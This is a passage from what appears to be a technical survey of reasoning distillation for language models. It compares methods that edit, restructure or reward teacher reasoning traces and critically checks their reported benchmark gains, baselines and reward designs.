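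The student is trained only on single paths that reached the correct answer, not on the whole tree. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.4 on MATH-500, compared with 47.0 before training and 44.0 after training on Sky-T1, a public set of traces from QwQ. But the two training sets come from different teachers, so we can't tell from this comparison what the tree contributes. A better baseline would be paths that the same two models generated without a search.

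Yin and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train the student to prefer correct paths to wrong ones. This made the original problem much worse, raising the share of MATH-500 problems without an answer from 5.4% to 31.8%. Several repairs, including restoring the imitation loss and masking the opening common to both paths, brought the share down to 5.8%. Accuracy was then 51.0, about what it had been before this stage. It is unclear whether shorter paths helped. In one comparison, replacing long paths with short ones cut the share of unanswered problems from 28.4% to 16.2%, but in the main experiment balancing the lengths raised it from 31.8% to 46.4%.

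### Editing and rebuilding finished traces

In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) keep the reasoning model as the teacher and edit its traces. Structure here means which approaches and checks a trace contains. Their method, DLCoT, uses a language model to split each trace into restating the problem, exploring approaches, verifying the result and giving the final answer. It then separates the individual approaches and checks, groups similar ones, and grades each as correct, incomplete or wrong. DLCoT deletes repeated approaches, keeps at least one from each group, and makes small edits to connect the remaining text. The student trains on the edited traces with the ordinary imitation loss.

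In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues also deleted the wrong approaches. Each cell gives the scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500:

| Student and teacher | Unedited | Repeats removed | Repeats and wrong approaches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ | 33.3 / 85.3 | 40.0 / 87.7 | 33.3 / 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, QwQ | 16.7 / 65.3 | 23.3 / 69.7 | 15.0 / 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7 / 91.7 | 53.3 / 91.4 | 40.0 / 88.2 |
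| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 / 61.7 | 8.3 / 62.8 | 6.7 / 65.5 |

With only three repetitions, most of the AIME differences could be due to chance. The MATH-500 scores are steadier, and removing wrong approaches lowered them by between 3.2 and 6.9 points for three of the four students. A student can learn how to recover from mistakes only from traces that contain them, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the removal deleted many mistakes that the teacher later corrected, along with some of the variety in its approaches.

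Both edits shorten the traces, but removing repeats mostly helps and removing wrong approaches mostly hurts, so shorter length alone probably doesn't explain the results. Redundancy isn't a full explanation either, because when Luo and colleagues removed only one or two repeats from DeepSeek-R1's traces, the Qwen student's AIME score fell from 46.7 to 38.3, and its MATH-500 score also fell. They report no control that deletes an equal amount of text at random.

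Other evidence suggests that leaving out text can help even when the text is chosen without analyzing its role. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that excluding the middle 20% of each trace from the reinforcement learning objective beat the standard method on all three benchmarks for both models tested. Similar masking also worked in on-policy distillation. Controlled compression studies, which rewrite the same traces to different lengths, test the effect of length more directly.

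*BRIDGE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the student to repair damaged traces. Li and colleagues had trained students to produce shuffled traces, whereas here the shuffled steps are the input and the student has to restore their structure, meaning their order and how they depend on each other. All the exercises shuffle the steps, and 70% also hide about 15% of them, or at least one. For the pens problem, the input might be "30 ÷ 5 = 6", a blank and "3 × 12 = 36". The student would have to move the multiplication to the front and fill in 36 − 6 = 30. The loss is the usual imitation loss, with the damaged trace ỹ in place of the problem x. Two stages of reinforcement learning follow. The student first completes traces with hidden steps, then rewrites the teacher's solutions to 568 problems that the student still gets wrong. Both stages reward correct answers and add a bonus for short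 ones.

On GSM8K, training Qwen2.5-3B to restore traces raised its score from 64.9 to 74.7, compared with 71.5 for ordinary imitation. The full method reached 76.2. Shuffling without masking scored 74.2, and masking without shuffling scored 73.9. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compare these two scores with 76.2 and conclude that shuffling and masking each contribute about 2 points. But they describe this as a test of the first stage, which scored 74.7. The differences from that score are only 0.5 and 0.8 points, which could easily be chance on 1,319 problems.

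The advantage over imitation may also come largely from shorter responses. The researchers cut off every response at 512 tokens. The imitation student averaged 374 tokens, and in one example it repeated the question 12 times until it hit the limit. The student trained to restore traces averaged 144. On the harder MATH-500, that student averaged 490 tokens, close to the limit, and scored 31.4, which was better than imitation (26.6) but worse than no training (36.4).

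### Whether the gains come from structure

The table compares the six methods. Each row uses one set of tests, so scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Method and test | What counts as structure | What the student produces | Imitation | Full method | Structural part removed or scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Scaffolding, 14B student, five tests | Type of each step | Signals and steps | 85.1 | 89.0 | 85.1 (random signals) |
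| UniCoTT graph, RoBERTa, CREAK | Links between explanations | An answer | 86.5 | 96.8 | 93.2 (part of the structure loss removed) |
| D-RPC, two students, AQUA and MATH | Choice of sub-problems | Path, solution and answer | 53.7 | 62.7 | 61.9 (no bank) |
| DLCoT, Qwen2.5-14B with QwQ, MATH-500 | Approaches and checks in a trace | An edited trace | 85.3 | 87.7 | Not tested |
| Marco-o1 v2, Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Types of step and their permitted order | One path from the tree | 44.0 | 51.4 | Not tested |
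| BRIDGE, first stage, Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Order and dependence of steps | A restored trace | 71.5 | 74.7 | 73.9 (no shuffling) |

D-RPC has the cleanest controls. Yang, Wang and colleagues kept the prompt and output format but gave the teacher either no paths or randomly chosen ones. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the bank of paths had reduced the number of distinct paths from 4,495 to 435. But accuracy, averaged over both students and both tests, was 61.9% without paths, 62.1% with random paths and 62.7% with matched ones. The version without a bank kept 92% of the gain over ordinary chains of thought, so consistent paths contributed very little.

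Cleaner data doesn't explain the gain either, since discarding the solutions with wrong answers gave an average of 62.3. The gain more likely came from more detailed solutions. The prompt for the ordinary baseline limited GPT-5.1 to six sentences, while D-RPC's called for a detailed explanation with as many sub-steps as necessary. Another baseline, whose prompt required named steps but also required them to be concise, averaged 53.3. This was no better than the ordinary baseline, so naming the steps was not enough. Writing out the path before the solution may also help, because the teacher still did this when it had no bank to draw on.

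A rough calculation suggests why consistent paths matter so little. On AQUA, the bank reduced the entropy of the path frequencies from 10.9 to 7.2 bits. At the Qwen student's final training loss of 0.30 per token, that reduction equals the total loss on about nine tokens. A detailed solution is much longer, and the bank does not make the solution's calculations more predictable.

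## Rewarding the student for choosing the teacher's sub-problems

The students in D-RPC learned their teacher's choice of sub-problems by imitation, and making those choices more consistent barely helped them. In *RLKD*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) see imitation itself as the obstacle, and they use reinforcement learning to reward a student for choosing the same sub-problems as its teacher. The AI conference AAAI published the paper in March 2026.

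Xu and colleagues divide each reasoning step into "meta-reasoning", which selects a sub-problem from several candidates, and "solving", which answers it. They use "structure" to mean the whole tree of candidates, including the branches the teacher didn't take. They argue that a student trained to predict a written trace memorizes the one path it records and never learns how to choose among the branches.

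### Converting a trace into plans, questions and answers

To compare two traces step by step, Xu and colleagues first convert each one into a list of triples. Each triple contains a plan that explains what to do next and why, a question that states the sub-problem, and an answer. Checks also count as steps. In one example, the fifth of six steps is to check whether a solution satisfies a constraint from the problem.

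The researchers used GPT-4o to convert the traces in OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces on mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. DeepSeek-V3 checked each conversion and sent back comments when it found a fault. They dropped a trace after three failed rewrites, which left 93,625 examples, about 82% of the set.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do the conversion, in three passes over the examples. The loss covered only the plans in the first pass and only the questions and answers in the second. The third pass covered both, with weights adjusted every 100 steps according to the size of the two losses. They don't report how often the converter divides a trace the way a person would.

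### Counting the matched steps

The reward compares the student's first triple with the teacher's first, the second with the second, and so on. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judges whether two texts match. If the plans match, the step earns 1. A different question halves this, and a different answer halves it again. At the first pair of plans that don't match, the count stops. With k as the position of that pair, the reward is

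$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{q_i + a_i}$$

where q_i is 1 if the questions at step i differ and 0 otherwise, and a_i does the same for the answers. If all the plans match, the count runs to the end of the shorter list.

In the pens problem, the teacher's trace has four steps, including the check. Suppose a student makes a mistake in the subtraction and leaves out the check:

| Step | Teacher's plan and answer | Student's plan and answer | Reward |
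|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the total: 36 | Find the total: 36 | 1 |
| 2 | Remove the gift: 30 | Remove the gift: 32 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Check the subtraction: correct | Share the rest: 6.4 | 0, count stops |
| 4 | Share the rest: 6 | – | – |

The student's total reward is 1.5 out of a possible 4. If it had subtracted correctly, it would have reached the right answer, but its reward would have risen only to 2. Sharing the pens is the student's third step and the teacher's fourth, so these steps are not compared with each other.

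### Group-relative policy optimization

RLKD turns this count into training with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. The student writes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i receives a total reward R_i. Its advantage is its distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

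Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as an average over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, token t of attempt i contributes

$$\min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i)$$

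Here ρ_{i,t} is the student's current probability for the token divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the attempt, and ρ̄_{i,t} is the same ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Clipping limits how far one update can go. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising the probability of a token that started at 0.5 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.6.

The student receives a single reward for the whole trace, although Xu and colleagues describe it as step-level guidance. Every token in an attempt therefore shares the same advantage. If the attempt in the table above scores below its group's average, training discourages the correct first step along with the wrong second one.

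The total reward gives three parts of the weight to accuracy, three to structure, two to format and two to the use of the right tags. Xu and colleagues use groups of four attempts. The next table works out the advantages for four attempts at the pens problem that all have the right format and tags:

| Attempt | Final answer | Structure reward | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, RLKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
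| Follows all four of the teacher's steps | 6 | 4 | 0.58 | 1.53 |
| Leaves out the check | 6 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Subtracts wrongly and leaves out the check | 6.4 | 1.5 | −1.73 | −0.72 |
| Takes 6 pens from one box, then adds up the rest | 6 | 0 | 0.58 | −1.04 |

The last attempt is correct but starts with a different plan, so it gets a lower advantage than the attempt with the wrong answer. This calculation uses the raw sum of matched steps. Xu and colleagues don't mention rescaling it, and the sum's average rises above 1 during training.

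The structure reward has a clear benefit when a group's attempts are all right or all wrong. Accuracy alone then gives every attempt the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from that group. With four attempts per group and a 10% success rate, all four fail 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A structure reward can still rank those attempts by how closely they follow the teacher.

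### Gains from two starting points

Xu and colleagues trained two students on 3,200 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1's traces as the reference. One was the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other was DeepSeek-AI's own 7-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from about 800,000 samples by imitation. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO without the structure reward served as baselines for the second student. Pass@1 is the average score of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts:

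| Model | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@64 | MATH-500 pass@1 | GPQA-Diamond pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.3 | 43.3 | 56.2 | 27.5 |
| Official instruct version | 14.6 | 50.0 | 81.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLKD | 21.0 | 70.0 | 73.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-AI's 7B student | 52.4 | 83.3 | 93.2 | 50.2 |
| The same with PPO | 52.9 | 83.3 | 94.0 | 50.7 |
| The same with GRPO | 52.3 | 83.3 | 93.7 | 49.8 |
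| The same with RLKD | 53.6 | 86.7 | 95.1 | 52.8 |

Starting from the base model, RLKD beat the official instruct version on AIME and GPQA-Diamond but scored well below it on MATH-500, with 74.4 against 82.4 in single runs. Xu and colleagues emphasize that RLKD needed only about 0.1% as much training data as the instruct version, which had nearly 3 million examples. Including the 93,625 converted traces used for the reward raises that share to about 3%.

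The gains for the already distilled student are small. RLKD leads GRPO by 1.3 points on AIME, but with 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, chance variation in the attempts alone could give that difference a standard error of up to 1.6 points. When Xu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts instead, GRPO was slightly ahead, 53.3 to 52.9. The rise in pass@64 from 83.3 to 86.7 amounts to one more problem solved. RLKD's leads over the better baseline, 1.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.1 on GPQA-Diamond, are also less than two standard errors. Still, RLKD leads on all three tests, so the structure reward may help a little.

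Xu and colleagues emphasize that the gains tend to be larger with repeated attempts, which they take as a sign that the student has learned to explore several branches. But the same pattern occurs without a structure reward. KDRL combines a task reward with a term that pulls the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on hard problems, KDRL tended to improve pass@32 by a larger proportion than pass@1.

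Repeated attempts are particularly uninformative on GPQA-Diamond because each question has only four options. Random guessing would pick the right option at least once in eight attempts on about 90% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁸), which is higher than the best pass@8 that Xu and colleagues report, 86.9%.

They also chose the equal weights for accuracy and structure by comparing scores on AIME 2024. Since AIME 2024 is one of their main tests, the reported AIME scores may be slightly too high.

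### The missing accuracy-only run

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the most, but the main results don't include a run that trained it using GRPO without the structure reward. Its improvement therefore combines the effects of the structure reward, the accuracy reward, and the format and tag rewards, which together make up 40% of the total weight.

The missing run matters a great deal with this base model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and true rewards raised it by 29.1. RLKD raised it by 17.7. A gain of this size on MATH-500 is therefore no evidence for any particular reward. Because the set-ups differ, random rewards might not have beaten RLKD in its own set-up. Yang, Huang and colleagues got a larger gain than RLKD from the same model by training it to imitate only ten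 worked solutions.

One explanation is that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards produced steady improvement and random or wrong ones produced little or none. The random-reward gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's release. Comparing RLKD on AIME 2025 with a student trained with GRPO alone would be a much better test of the structure reward.

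Answer format could explain part of the gain on GPQA-Diamond. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied four 7-billion-parameter models, two of them based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training had taught the models to put the final answer in a box, which is where common scoring programs look for it. With these programs, the average gain on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points. With a program that also read answers from the text, the gain was only 4.0 points. Lyu didn't test GPQA-Diamond or RLKD, but RLKD explicitly rewards format, so its gain needs the same check.

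### Dissimilar problems and varied paths

Xu and colleagues also compared RLKD directly with imitation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the 3,200 training problems least similar to the test problems. Over 100 training steps, scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond rose with RLKD and fell with imitation. They conclude that imitation teaches a student to memorize reasoning paths, while RLKD teaches reasoning that generalizes.

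The fall under imitation is plausible. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 1,000 long DeepSeek-R1 traces, its average score on competition problems dropped from 24.6 to 16.6. But a few thousand long traces are a weak form of imitation training for a model of this size. RLKD's student also received a reward for right answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the structure reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. Training a third student with GRPO on the same problems, without the structure reward, would have shown how much that reward added.

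For more direct evidence about branches, Xu and colleagues measured how much a model's attempts differ from one another. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 500 problems, converted them into triples, and turned each step's text into a vector e_i, so that similar texts have similar vectors. With u as the mean of the 16 vectors for a given step, the diversity score is

$$D = \left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\cos(e_i, u)\right)^{-1}$$

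The score is 1 if all 16 texts are the same. It would be 1.41 if half the attempts started the pens problem with one plan and half with another whose vector was perpendicular to the first plan's. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its distilled student, and the student's score moved toward the teacher's during RLKD training.

This shows that the student's attempts became more varied, but not that it learned the teacher's branches, because different wording or wandering off topic also raises the score. The measurement again includes no student trained with GRPO alone.

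It is also unclear why the reward should teach branching at all, since it compares the student with a single teacher trace, the same path that imitation would copy. Suppose that on many similar problems the teacher starts with plan A 70% of the time and plan B 30% of the time, and that both work equally well. If the student chooses A with probability q, its expected credit for matching the first plan is

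$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at q = 1, so the reward favors a student that always chooses A. The imitation loss is lowest at q = 0.7, the teacher's proportion. With enough training, the structure reward would therefore erase the variety that imitation preserves, which is the opposite of Xu and colleagues' premise. The rise in diversity suggests that 100 training steps are too few for this to happen, or that other parts of the reward prevent it.

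*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) also draws the opposite contrast, as its title states. The reinforcement learning it studied rewards verifiable answers, so the comparison doesn't cover a structure reward, but it makes it harder to assume that imitation is narrow.

### What matching by position rewards

Comparing steps by position makes sense when only one sequence is right. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) uses a similar reward on puzzles that each have a single optimal sequence, and gives credit for the part that matches from the start. But most mathematics problems allow the steps to be done in several valid orders. A student that swaps two independent steps gets no credit for either of them or for anything that follows, even if the rest of its solution matches the teacher's.

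The sum also favors long traces, up to the length of the teacher's. Each matched step adds to the reward, even if it is a redundant check, so a student that finds a shorter solution gets a smaller reward. Steps beyond the end of the teacher's list don't change the reward.

In practice, the reward depends mostly on the opening of a trace. In Xu and colleagues' training curves, the average structure reward rose from about 0.5 to about 1.5. If each plan had the same chance m of matching and every match earned full credit, the expected reward over a long trace would be m/(1 − m). An average of 1.5 would then mean a 60% chance of a match at each step. Only 13% of attempts would match the teacher's first four plans (0.6⁴), so later choices would rarely affect the reward.

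The accuracy reward only partly answers these objections. It still rewards correct solutions by other routes, but accuracy and structure have equal weight, so a correct answer adds only as much reward as one fully matched step. In the group of four attempts at the pens problem, the correct solution by another route had the lowest advantage. The accuracy reward makes up for the missing structure reward when the rest of the group matches little of the teacher's trace, but it does so less as the student learns to match more.

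### Later structure rewards

Several later methods keep the teacher's trace as a reference but compare it more flexibly. The closest to RLKD is the reward that Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SPEAR*. It extracts a list of "anchors" from each trace, such as equations in mathematics or pairs of verbs and objects in science. It then finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of anchors that appears in both traces in the same order, with gaps allowed:

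$$R_{\text{structure}} = \frac{2\,|\mathrm{LCS}|}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here n_s and n_t are the numbers of anchors in the student's and teacher's traces. Gaps no longer stop the count, and unnecessary steps lower the score. If each calculation in the pens problem is one anchor, a correct student that leaves out the check scores 6/7, or 0.86, whereas RLKD gives it 2 out of 4. The solution that starts by taking 6 pens from one box shares only the final division with the teacher's and scores 0.29. Li, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that valid solutions in a different order can still receive lower rewards.

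With this reward added to GRPO at half the weight of accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained an average of 2.2 points on four tests, and Qwen3-4B gained 2.3. Unlike RLKD's results from the base model, these come with accuracy-only runs from the same starting point. Li, Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the reward for the Llama student:

| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 25.8 |
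| Full reward | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| No structure reward | 28.4 | 29.8 |
| Anchors compared without regard to order | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Stock words such as "wait" as anchors | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| No accuracy reward | 25.4 | 26.8 |

Ignoring the order of the anchors removed the whole benefit of the structure reward, which is direct evidence that order matters. Without the accuracy reward, however, the student did about as well as with no training, so rewarding it for resembling the teacher was not enough on its own. The differences are also small. On MATH-500, scores of 30.6 and 28.2 are 12 problems apart. The researchers say they averaged three runs, but every score in this column corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 500, as it would after a single run.

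*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser idea of structure. A language model gives each step one of 20 labels, such as "Apply Theorem" or "Check Validity", and the reward measures how well the student's sequence of labels agrees with the teacher's. The reward combines "fitness", which penalizes missing steps, and "precision", which penalizes unnecessary ones and has no counterpart in RLKD's sum. Traces grew longer when the researchers rewarded only fitness and shorter when they rewarded only precision.

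Lee and colleagues leave AIME 2024 and MATH-500 out of their averages because they consider them possibly contaminated. On five other tests, their reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 19.9 to 22.5 with GRPO but lowered it from 22.3 to 20.8 with PPO. The largest gain came with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The average of the five GSPO scores rose from 17.2 to 30.7, although the researchers report the second average as 32.5. More than half of that gain comes from 11 more correct answers on a 30-question Korean entrance exam.

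Deng and colleagues avoid early mismatches by starting the student from a different point in the teacher's solution each time. Given the problem and the teacher's first few steps, the student generates private reasoning and then the next step. The reward is the textual similarity between this step and the teacher's, so a different choice at one step doesn't affect the reward for later ones. Textual similarity measures wording and content as well as structure.

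Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on about 1,000 hard problems gave a reported average score of 27.6, compared with 24.5 for accuracy-only training and 25.9 for rewarding the similarity of the whole solution at once. The seven test scores actually average 26.9, which is 2.4 points above accuracy-only training. Some of these scores come from single runs and others are averages over 32 runs. On the three tests with 32 runs, the advantage over accuracy-only training is 0.4 points.

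None of these three projects compared its reward with RLKD's. All three also reward resemblance to the teacher, whether or not the teacher's choice helps the student. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) proposes measuring that help directly, by estimating how the student's expected final reward changes when the teacher's step replaces the student's own. In the pens problem, a student that takes 6 pens from one box and usually finishes correctly would gain almost nothing from the teacher's plan, so there would be no reason to push it toward that plan.

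*Rebellious Student* (2026) reverses the usual preference. Its teacher is the same model as the student, but given extra information about the problem. When an attempt succeeds, training gives more weight to tokens to which the student assigned a higher probability than the teacher did, which strengthens the student's own choices.

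## The view that the trace must suit the student

If the value of a teacher's step depends on what the student can do with it, the best trace for one student may be a poor one for another. Some researchers go further and argue that a trace teaches well when it is close to what the student could have written itself, whatever its structure. The most common measure of closeness is the trace's perplexity under the untrained student:

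$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the imitation loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the student gives the teacher's tokens a typical probability of 0.5. At a perplexity of 1, the student already predicts every token with certainty, so imitating the trace would teach it nothing.

### Small students and long traces

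Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. To vary the length, they took long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. To vary the size of the teacher, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the difference in average score over five mathematics tests:

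| Student | Long minus short traces | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

They call this the learnability gap. All five students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and all five larger ones learned more from long traces. This consistent pattern is better evidence than any single difference, since each score comes from one run. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point difference.

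The effect of teacher size is less clear. Both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher, so only the three smallest models did better with the small one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student was also its own small teacher, so those traces were about as close as they could be to what it would write. Yet it scored 39.4 with them and 39.7 with traces from a model 24 times its size.

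Li, Yue and colleagues looked at closeness by comparing how highly the student ranked each token before and after training, and found that the rankings of stylistic tokens such as "wait", "But" and "Let" changed most. They attribute the gap to small models' limited capacity and knowledge, and found a smaller gap in a student specialized in mathematics. The amount of data must matter too, since DeepSeek-AI's 1.5-billion-parameter student, also built on a mathematics model, did well after training on about 100 times as many samples, mostly long traces.

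Their remedy, Mix Distillation, takes one example in five from the harder source and the rest from the easier one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with mixed lengths, against 43.4 with short traces alone and 40.3 with long ones alone. Mixing the two teachers gave 45.8, about 6 points more than either teacher alone. For the Llama student of the same size, mixing added about 2 points to the better single source. The one-in-five share gave the Qwen student its highest average on these same tests, so its reported gains are probably slightly overstated. If only a trace's closeness to the student mattered, adding long traces to short ones should have lowered the scores.

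### Detail, format and the choice of teacher

A solution can also fail to suit a student by explaining too much or too little. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had GPT-4o write solutions at six levels of detail and trained seven small students on them. BLOOM 3B, an older and weaker model, scored 18.2% on GSM8K with the least detailed solutions, 23.8% at the third level and 20.9% at the sixth, the most detailed. Gemma 2B rose from 49.7% at the first level to 53.5% at the sixth. The best level for a student also varied by test. Gemma did best at the third level on MATH and at the first on StrategyQA.

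The benefit of detail doesn't come from length. When the researchers padded the least detailed solutions with filler to about the length of level-five ones, Gemma's score on GSM8K fell from 47.6% to 46.6%. With real level-five solutions, it scored 52.9%.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite its solutions in other formats. They count dividing a problem into sub-problems as a format, so their term covers some structure too. They conclude that format has little effect on small students, but their results for symbolic logic contradict this. Translating the solutions into symbols lowered the score in 26 of 28 comparisons. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, BLOOM 3B's score fell from 54.9% to 41.1%.

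The most accurate teacher did not always produce the best student. On mathematics, students learned more from model-written solutions than from human ones, even though the human solutions were more accurate. On StrategyQA, the human explanations worked much better. Chen, Sun and colleagues judge whether a solution suits a student by the student's score and don't measure closeness separately. Their results show that the best trace depends on the student and the task, but not that closeness is the reason.

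### Correct human solutions against wrong model traces

Human solutions allow a sharper test, because they are correct but unlike a model's own text. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained students on human solutions, on traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT with right answers, and on traces from the same teacher with wrong answers. These are the scores, in per cent, for the student Gemma-2-2B:

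| Test | Human solutions | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| MATH-500 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22 | 29 | 26 |

Training on wrong traces worked better than training on correct human solutions on all three tests, a stronger result than Yu and colleagues' finding that wrong traces work almost as well as right ones. The researchers measured closeness to the student by perplexity and by the loss at the start of training. On MATH, the starting loss was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for right model traces and 0.58 for wrong ones.

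The 27-billion-parameter teacher paraphrased the human solutions, without adding detail, to bring them closer to the student's distribution while keeping them correct. The MATH-500 score rose from 17% to 20% for the small student and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which did better with the paraphrases than with the teacher's own correct traces. But paraphrasing lowered the perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, or about 0.03 in loss per token. Such a small change is unlikely to explain a 7-point gain, so the paraphrases may have helped in some way that perplexity doesn't capture.

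Another of their experiments shows that closeness is not enough. They asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The student's starting loss on these was 0.59, so they were almost as close to the student as the correct traces. After training on them, the student scored 8% on MATH-500, below the 12% it scored without any training. Ordinary wrong traces are far less flawed. Of ten that the researchers read, six had only minor problems.

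Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong answers from the same teacher. The two other students showed similar gaps. A Countdown attempt that misses the target fails the whole task, whereas a wrong answer in algebra often follows a mostly sound derivation.

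### Solutions polished by a stronger model

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempt 100,000 problems eight times each, and kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. GPT-5.2 polished these solutions and, separately, solved the same problems from scratch. A reward model, a network trained to rate solutions, scored each set for quality.

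They trained the student in two ways. One was ordinary imitation. The other, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token, which gives the same gradient as the −p loss that Yu and colleagues tested. The last two columns give average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Training solutions | Quality score | Perplexity | Ordinary imitation | Dynamic fine-tuning |
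|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Supplied with the problems | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| Student's own, polished by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |

With dynamic fine-tuning, the ranking by quality is exactly the reverse of the ranking by usefulness. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the style of GPT-5.2, which replaced the student's spaced-out equations and linking words with dense notation when it polished the traces. They measured the shift using token counts and perplexity.

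The full paradox depends on the loss, however. With ordinary imitation, training on GPT-5.2's own solutions worked slightly better than training on the student's, although GPT-5.2's were the furthest from the student's. Dynamic fine-tuning gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so the student learns little from unfamiliar text almost by design. Polishing still lowered the score by about 3 points under both losses. With dynamic fine-tuning, two-thirds of that drop came from one test, Minerva Math, and the drop shrank to 0.2 points at one of the other settings tried.

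The researchers then asked for corrections in the student's own style. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct produced solutions with a perplexity of 1.46, and the student reached 39.1 with dynamic fine-tuning. GPT-5.2's version led to 38.2, even though its perplexity was 1.78, well above the 1.52 of the student's own text. As another measure of closeness, GPT-5.2 rated how well each set preserved the student's equations, hypotheses and trial steps. On a five-point scale, its style-matched solutions scored 4.07 and its ordinary polished ones 4.26. The style-matched set was therefore further from the student by this measure, although it was the better training set. Closeness can't explain the whole ranking, and corrections evidently help when the student can absorb them.

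### From fixed text to the student's own attempts

White-box distillation, the older method of matching the teacher's full next-token distribution, usually minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over tokens v, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

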